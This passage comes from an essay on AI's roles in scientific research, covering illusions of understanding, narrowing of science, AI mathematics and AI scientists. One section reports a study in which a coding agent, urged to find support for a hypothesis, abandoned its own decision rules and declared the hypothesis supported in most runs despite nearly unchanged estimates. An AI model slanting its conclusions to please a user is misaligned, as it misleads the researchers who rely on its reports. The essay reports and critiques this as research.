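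Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can simulate people in "any experiment expressible in natural language". That range leaves out the parts of life that Crockett says computer tasks miss. Crockett asked whether such models explain our ability to climb mountains, cure cancer, explore space and create art, nearly the same achievements that the Centaur paper lists in its opening. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects that Centaur is a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because predicting a choice doesn't explain how someone made it.

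Centaur also fails on some written tasks. Nautilus reports that it rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" as morally equivalent to cutting it off "to shave him". When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1, though they say this may be partly due to how they formatted the questions.

*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, calls their critique correct but incomplete. It distinguishes Surrogates that replace participants from tools that make it easier to study diverse people. Cross-cultural studies are expensive, and some marginalised communities resist the usual recruitment methods. The reply argues that language models can lower these barriers as long as researchers check the results with humans.

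*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes this kind of use. Researchers try out a questionnaire on simulated respondents and read the model's written reasoning to see whether different demographic groups would understand a question in the same way. They then give the improved version to real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models on Lithuanian questionnaires about work, similarly concludes that models can't simply replace human samples but are useful as cheap pilots. For ten of the models, on one questionnaire, the apparent match with the structure of human answers was no better than shuffling the questions could produce.

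The reply's distinction is sound and answers the charge that any use of simulated people narrows psychology, but it is less reassuring about how researchers will behave. A team that has spent $2,125 on a simulated study may struggle to get $375,000 for the human one, particularly if the simulation produced a clear result. Pilots also affect which studies happen. The Nautilus essayist once helped develop a method of studying language by tracking people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions. Almost nothing was known then about how language guides eye movements, so a model would have had no data from which to predict whether the method would work. Checking a model against humans afterwards doesn't help if its forecast has already discouraged researchers from running the study.

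Simulation also can't make up for missing evidence about the people researchers find hardest to reach. Peng and colleagues found their twins less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. The reply also mentions historical populations, but researchers can't check a simulated medieval farmer's answers against those of real ones. A language model could still serve as a Quant by helping historians search letters and court records.

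### What a Quant would do

Quants analyse data and also prepare them, often by adding labels. By 2024 biologists were using AI to label cell types and proteins, and social scientists were discussing models that would label the meaning of texts and images. Messeri and Crockett note that when a model finds patterns too complex for people to understand, some researchers also want AI to produce a simpler explanation that stays faithful to the model.

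Crockett already uses tools of this kind. *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026) describes how Crockett uses machine learning to study public discussion on social media, where millions of posts would be hard to read any other way. Crockett says that language models now let the laboratory pursue questions that were out of reach a few years ago. The paper asks for tools built for particular tasks, open models with proper documentation, and continued funding for interviews and ethnography, which can address parts of social life that are hard to quantify.

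Using patterns that nobody understands is riskier than using labels. In *Snake Oil or Panacea*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) tested methods that use language models to predict people's judgements, such as how severe a disease is, from written descriptions of the task. The methods often relied on accidental patterns in the data. Under new experimental conditions, some predictions were far off, and some reversed the true relationship.

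Suppose every severe case in a dataset of descriptions happens to mention a hospital. A model could then predict severity from the word "hospital". Researchers usually check a model on cases they held back from the same dataset, but those cases contain the same coincidence, so the model passes. A person who could read the model's rule would spot the problem. This is a practical reason to want patterns people can understand, whether or not prediction counts as explanation.

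### Is a model that codes interviews a Quant or a Surrogate?

Social scientists who interview people usually have assistants code the transcripts under headings such as guilt or religious duty. Messeri and Crockett would call a language model that does this a Quant, because it helps analyse interviews that already exist. But the model also stands in for a human coder, and its labels become the data for the next stage of the study.

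Whether a model is a Surrogate depends more on whose response the study is about than on whether the model replaces a person, because all four roles replace human work of some kind. If a team uses a model to apply written rules for what counts as religious duty to someone else's words, the model is a Quant, and the team can check it against a trained coder. If the team wants to measure how sincere each speaker sounds to an ordinary listener, a model that supplies the listener's reaction is a Surrogate, and the team should check it against a varied group of listeners.

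Researchers can miss a bias if they mistake which job a model is doing. In one of the studies by Peng and colleagues, digital twins rated the creativity of ideas and marked ideas down for coming from humans. A researcher who treated this as routine scoring might never compare the ratings with those of real people. Chiron uses one model as both a Quant, estimating traits such as anxiety from what people have written, and a Surrogate, answering questions as simulated participants. Each job needs its own check, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Chiron's trait scores correlated at only 0.390 with people's own reports, which was higher than the other models' scores but far below its 0.873 for the effects of experiments.

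### Mathematics

Messeri and Crockett list mathematics among the frontiers that researchers hoped AI would open, and in 2026 it did. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). In November the company released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers therefore takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer, whereas many researchers had expected close to *n*².

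A model that writes proofs is an unusual Quant, as it may have no dataset to analyse. But it does fulfil the hope of going beyond what human mathematicians had managed. Proofs also have an advantage over the disease-severity predictions, because they include the reasoning and people or software can check every step.

In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this use of AI, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but complained that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, although solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. According to Ross, Crockett made a similar point in the November talk, quoting a Dartmouth professor who said that "just answering the questions is not the point", because people learn from the work of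 solving them.

The medallists are right that a correct proof can leave everyone as puzzled as before. Software can confirm that each line follows from the last without anyone learning why the theorem is true. Yet mathematicians can learn from a proof they didn't write. Outside researchers have since re-proved OpenAI's faster method of multiplication. Terence Tao, one of the medallists, wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) after an AI model helped find a counterexample to that conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Digesting one result takes an expert's time, and OpenAI released hundreds of results in a day.

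## Do the four visions lead to producing more and understanding less?

Messeri and Crockett's warning rests on five claims:

1. Scientists imagine AI as a partner with superhuman abilities.
2. People trust sources that seem objective and seem to understand a subject deeply.
3. People who rely on what others know overestimate how much they understand themselves.
4. Tools that scientists trust, and that help them publish more, spread through science.
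5. As the tools spread, scientists ask a narrower range of questions from fewer standpoints.

A standpoint is a perspective shaped by a person's place in society, including their background and training. It affects what they notice, ask and can know. Epistemic trust means relying on a person or tool for accurate information. Messeri and Crockett say that better models won't remove the risks, and may increase them by making the tools seem more human. They don't say that epistemic trust is always a mistake, or that scientists should never use AI.

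### Three illusions and two monocultures

Messeri and Crockett take the term "monoculture" from farming, where growing only one crop is efficient but lets a single disease destroy the whole field. They use it for a science in which one approach has displaced the others. Scientists in a monoculture of knowing favour the questions and methods that suit AI, while those in a monoculture of knowers favour the standpoints that can be expressed through AI tools, mostly those of the developers and of socially dominant groups.

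An illusion of understanding is a mistaken belief about how well one understands something. The Perspective describes three:

| Illusion | What the scientist wrongly believes | Related monoculture | Roles that invite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory depth | "I understand this in more depth than I do" | None needed | Quants especially, and any tool that predicts without explaining |
| Exploratory breadth | The hypotheses AI can test are all the testable ones | Knowing | Surrogates and Quants, which favour what researchers can quantify, and Oracles and Arbiters that scientists value for their predictions |
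| Objectivity | AI has no standpoint, or can represent every standpoint | Knowers | Oracles and Arbiters (no standpoint), Surrogates (every standpoint) |

The team studying charitable giving could fall for all three illusions. If a Quant predicted donations with 97 per cent accuracy, the team might think they knew why people give. Because donation records can't show what a gift means to the person who receives it, they might stop asking that question without noticing. They might also assume that 2,000 simulated donors represented everyone.

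Science had monocultures before AI. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers asked people about their behaviour more and observed it less, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Messeri and Crockett also argue that when scientists were nearly all alike, they mistook their shared standpoint for an objective one. Messeri and Crockett fear that supposedly objective AI would bring this mistake back just as science is becoming more diverse.

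### Do scientists trust AI as a superhuman partner?

Messeri and Crockett quote papers that call AI tools "partners for scientists", and Crockett complained to Scientific American about tools being "framed as humanlike and superhuman". They also cite experiments showing that people are more willing to trust AI when a task seems objective, needs deliberation or is difficult, when human bias would be unwelcome, and when they have too much work. Research often meets all these conditions.

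People also like explanations that are simple, broad, reductive and quantitative, and the four roles offer these qualities. An Oracle simplifies a whole literature, a Surrogate is meant to cover all of humanity, a Quant produces numbers, and an Arbiter reduces a paper to a score.

This case is plausible, but it applies psychologists' findings about other people to scientists. One of the cited studies was of service workers who had more customers to handle, and another was of laypeople's preferences. The results may also become outdated quickly, a possibility Messeri and Crockett raise about studies of trust in AI.

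More recent evidence suggests that at least some scientists are wary. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), Ai2, an institute that builds AI tools for science, interviewed 17 scientists about what they want to verify and keep under human control. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026), Pennock refuses to call such agents "scientists" and argues that they can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Seventeen interviews can't show how much scientists in general trust AI, and people who want to check a tool's work may not do it when a deadline is close. But scientists clearly argue about the idea of a superhuman partner, and many don't accept it.

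### Does relying on AI inflate a scientist's sense of understanding?

Psychologists can detect an illusion of explanatory depth by asking people to explain something they think they understand. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood things such as bicycles and zips, then had them explain the mechanism in detail, which made them much less confident. Chromik and colleagues later found that people who had seen explanations of an AI model's behaviour felt they understood the model but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases.

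Messeri and Crockett also cite experiments on how people judge their own understanding when they rely on other sources of knowledge. Online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had no new grounds for saying so. People who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for knowledge of their own. Students who answered test questions with help from AI overestimated what they knew.

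Unlike these participants, scientists regularly have to explain their work to reviewers, students and rivals, and having to explain something is what broke the illusion in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment. Messeri and Crockett list it as an open question whether expertise in a field protects people from illusions about that field. But scientists also use AI outside their expertise, where people trust it more, according to research Messeri and Crockett cite. And if a language model writes both the paper and the reply to its reviewers, the scientist may never have to explain the work.

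The Perspective's most direct evidence about scientists is the prediction–explanation fallacy, in which scientists treat a model that predicts well as if it showed how the data came about. Messeri and Crockett also point to overoptimistic claims in research that uses machine learning. But a scientist can overestimate a model's accuracy without overestimating how well they understand the phenomenon.

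*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* (Cruz, 2026) compares language models with calculators. Calculators may have weakened our mental arithmetic, but our collective understanding of arithmetic survived because they follow exact rules that anyone can look up. Language models can give a different plausible answer each time and obscure their sources. Cruz cites studies in which people who relied on language models learned less, but calls this research new and preliminary. Learning less involves an illusion of understanding only if people believe they have learned more than they have.

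Cruz also says that language models can't think, because they contradict themselves without noticing. This claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematics they produced in 2026, but the comparison with calculators doesn't depend on it.

### Is dependence on AI a new problem?

Scientists have always relied on work they couldn't do themselves. Ortmann argues in *Of opaque oracles* that depending on AI raises no new problem. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) write in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that Ortmann thinks scientists need only establish that the AI is reliable.

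Heidari and Mohseni reply that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, which they consider a separate aim of science. When a biologist relies on a statistician, somebody in the community still understands the statistics and can answer questions about them. If no human understands an AI's result, the community has no such person. They hold this view even assuming that AI is more accurate and less biased than people at the core tasks of science.

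Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different benefits. But neither position settles whether scientists have illusions of understanding. Messeri and Crockett claim that people lose track of where their own understanding ends. An astronomer who uses software she knows she doesn't understand depends on it but has no such illusion.

Another objection is that understanding can be practical as well as explanatory. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), Stuart defends the practical kind, which consists of skills that people learn, control and are responsible for having. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays understands something that an untrained person with perfect eyesight doesn't, even if the radiologist can't describe the method. Stuart argues that AI can't have this understanding, but that scientists can gain more of it by using AI as a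 tool or collaborator to improve their skills.

On this account, a laboratory could understand more while explaining no more than before. But the account also strengthens the worry of Hosseini and colleagues about students who never do tedious work by hand. *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming* (2026), a comment in Nature, extends that worry to scientific training in general. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)*, a roundup of AI in the life sciences, attributes the comment to Messeri and Crockett. They write that junior researchers acquire tacit knowledge, such as a sense of what reasonable data look like, by doing entry-level work, and will need it to supervise AI.

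This argument is stronger than the one about illusions because it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken about what they understand. It still needs evidence from studies that follow laboratory trainees for years.

### Why the tools spread

Messeri and Crockett expect AI to spread because it seems trustworthy and promises more and better research. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) gives the simpler reason that funders favour AI projects and universities reward fast publication. These incentives make the tools attractive regardless of their effect on understanding. In a 2025 global survey of researchers, 58 per cent used AI in their work, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, but only 27 per cent felt adequately trained.

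So trust may matter less than the Perspective suggests. A scientist who doubts a tool may still use it to keep up with colleagues, so science could narrow even if nobody saw AI as superhuman. Crockett moves toward this view in a later essay, adding that technology companies now fund more social science, which encourages researchers to choose questions that suit the tools and the companies.

### Has science narrowed?

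The largest test so far is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to find the AI-assisted papers among 41.3 million in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. According to a summary by the University of Chicago, where one of the team works, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63 per cent and engagement between scientists by 22 per cent.

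The proposed mechanism is that AI users move to areas that already have plenty of data, where progress is easy to measure. Messeri and Crockett had described a similar mechanism two years earlier. The researchers describe "lonely crowds", popular topics on which many papers cite the same work but interact little with each other. A letter in Nature, *Will AI spark a scientific renaissance* (2026), calls the 22 per cent a drop in collaboration, but that suggests smaller or fewer teams, which the figure does not measure.

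These figures measure narrowing in what scientists study. Papers and citations can't show whether scientists also have an illusion of exploratory breadth, which is a mistaken belief about what they have left out. A physicist might move to a data-rich topic to get a job and know full well what the field is neglecting. Testing for the illusion would require asking AI users what share of their field's questions their tools can address, then comparing the answers with an independent estimate. Hao's team didn't do this, and it would be a much smaller and cheaper study than theirs.

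The scientists who adopt AI may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with, so AI may not have tripled anyone's output. The study also covers only the natural sciences, whereas Messeri and Crockett thought the human sciences were especially vulnerable because many of their questions are hard to quantify.

The citation figures pose a problem for both sides. In the May comment, Messeri and Crockett warn against treating them as a win for science, since people may be citing a fashionable field. That's fair, but in 2024 they used citations as evidence that teams diverse in ethnicity and gender produce more impactful science. If citations are a poor measure of what AI contributes, that evidence for diversity is weak too.

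We know less about a monoculture of knowers. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the diversity of criticisms, because the human reviewers mostly raised different points. A panel made up only of AI reviewers would probably be less diverse, since the AI reviewers' scores agreed closely in Baumann and colleagues' study of conference papers.

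### When shared advice does harm

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to find out when a monoculture of knowing would hurt. Each simulated team has a research strategy *d*, a list of *N* yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain method to screen drugs. The strategy's success, or fitness, is the average score of its decisions:

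*f*(*d*) = (1/*N*) × Σ φᵢ(*d*ᵢ; *S*(*d*ᵢ))

Here *d*ᵢ is one decision, *S*(*d*ᵢ) is the set of *K* other decisions that affect its value, and φᵢ is its score given those others. A team can perfect one decision at a time when *K* is 0, but as *K* grows, changing one decision can lower the scores of several others.

In each round, a team may copy its most successful neighbour if that would raise its score. Otherwise, it changes one decision within its expertise or asks an AI tool, which gives advice on only some of the decisions.

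Suppose the tool recommends the same screening method to every team, and all their results improve. The best treatment might require both a different screening method and a pill that patients can take at home. If making only one of these changes worsens a team's results, the teams will keep their current approach and never find the better combination.

Uniform advice helped only when teams could separate the AI's part of the problem from the rest and used the AI moderately. Otherwise teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Having the AI choose at random among several good recommendations also helped only with separable problems. Tailoring the advice to each team's other decisions helped in a much wider range of conditions.

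The simulation shows that a monoculture can do harm without anyone having an illusion, since the simulated teams have no beliefs about how widely they have searched. But Fazelpour and colleagues chose how uniform the AI's advice would be, and real tools may give more varied advice. The simulated teams also get exact measures of how well they are doing, which real scientists rarely have.

### How varied are AI coding agents?

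In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a task from an earlier project. In that project, 73 human teams had used the same data to investigate whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and had reached very different estimates. Each agent did the task 20 times, designing the analysis, writing and running the code, and drawing a conclusion without human help.

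The agents didn't converge on one method. Claude Code tried an average of 52.9 statistical models per run and Codex 17.9, compared with 15.9 for a random sample of 20 human teams. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically compatible with no effect. Telling the agents that the researcher opposed immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions.

When the researchers told Claude Code more directly to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly dropped its rules for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four out of six to be negative and statistically significant. Similarly, among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

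This is good evidence against the idea that AI must make everyone analyse data the same way. It is weaker evidence against a monoculture of knowing, which also concerns the choice of questions, because here the researchers supplied the question. The agents could also search the web, where they might have found published work on this well-known dataset. Both results could hold if AI users crowd into fewer topics but analyse them in many ways.

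### The loop, and AI scientists that do every job

Messeri and Crockett predicted a loop in which Surrogates create work for Quants, and faster research then creates work for Arbiters and Oracles. The second half is easy to see in 2026, when conferences with record numbers of submissions are trying out AI reviewers. The link between Surrogates and Quants is weaker. Answers from 2,000 simulated donors need no more analysis than answers from 2,000 real ones, so a Surrogate creates work for a Quant only if researchers use it to collect far more data than before. Institutions can also interrupt the loop. According to the May comment, the US National Institutes of Health now limits each lead researcher to six grant proposals a year, which reduces the need for an Arbiter because there are fewer proposals to judge.

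An AI scientist, a system that carries out most or all stages of a study, could run much of the loop by itself. Messeri and Crockett mention proposals for AI scientists in their opening sentence but don't treat the AI scientist as a separate role.

On one day in May 2026, *Nature* published three papers on such systems, summarised in *Five Things (May 23, 2026)*. Google's Co-Scientist, a hypothesis generator, proposed existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and the drugs then showed promise in laboratory tests. Google DeepMind's ERA found 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human methods on a public leaderboard. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed a glaucoma drug, ripasudil, for a common cause of blindness, and suggested a follow-up experiment that pointed to a possible new target. Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental directions,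 data analyses and main figures in its paper.

Co-Scientist is mainly an Oracle and ERA mainly a Quant, while Robin is both. None of them is much of a Surrogate, because the promising drugs still needed testing on real cells. Systems no longer fit very neatly into the four categories, but the categories still help in deciding what to check. For example, a biologist can check Robin's work as an Oracle by testing its hypothesis in a dish, and its work as a Quant by rerunning its analysis on new data.

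The four roles are less helpful for understanding the failure that Alizadeh and colleagues found. Claude Code's estimates held up, so it did well as a Quant in the narrow sense, but it then reported the wrong conclusion. Interpreting the results falls between data analysis and peer review, and none of the four roles specifically covers it. When people did every stage, a co-author might have objected to a wrong conclusion, but if one AI scientist does everything, including reviewing its own paper, a reader may be the first person to question it.

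### Remedies

Messeri and Crockett ask researchers to first decide which role they want AI to fill, because the risks differ by role. They consider the risks low for routine tasks such as writing emails, and for code that researchers could have written themselves with enough time. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* reports a similar rule from a genomics symposium, that trainees should use AI for a task only if they could comfortably do it themselves and check the result. The rule is sensible, but it excludes the tasks for which AI is most tempting.

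For those tasks, Messeri and Crockett recommend teams of people from varied backgrounds and disciplines. They cite evidence that interdisciplinary teams produce more trustworthy AI research in biology and medicine. A team that replaces its statistician with AI saves a salary but loses the person best able to spot a bad analysis. They also want young scientists to study the philosophy and social study of science, and researchers to be wary of company models whose workings are trade secrets. Crockett would require colleagues to be more open about industry funding.

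Others have proposed records that would make illusions easier to catch. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, suggests that researchers keep a short log of the choices AI influenced. Heidari and Mohseni would label some findings as verified but not yet understood. General anaesthesia fit that description for more than a century, as doctors used it without understanding how it worked. Adding the label takes little effort, and it would counter an illusion of explanatory depth by showing readers what nobody can yet explain.

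None of this would prevent a monoculture. Messeri and Crockett accept that the risk remains even when everyone uses AI competently, because AI-assisted research can crowd out other work by being faster. They ask scientists to reconsider whether they want so many papers, and cite evidence that publishing more papers slows the arrival of new ideas. Hao and colleagues propose rewarding research in areas with little data, according to the University of Chicago. Funders could do that now, before psychologists find out whether scientists have illusions of understanding.
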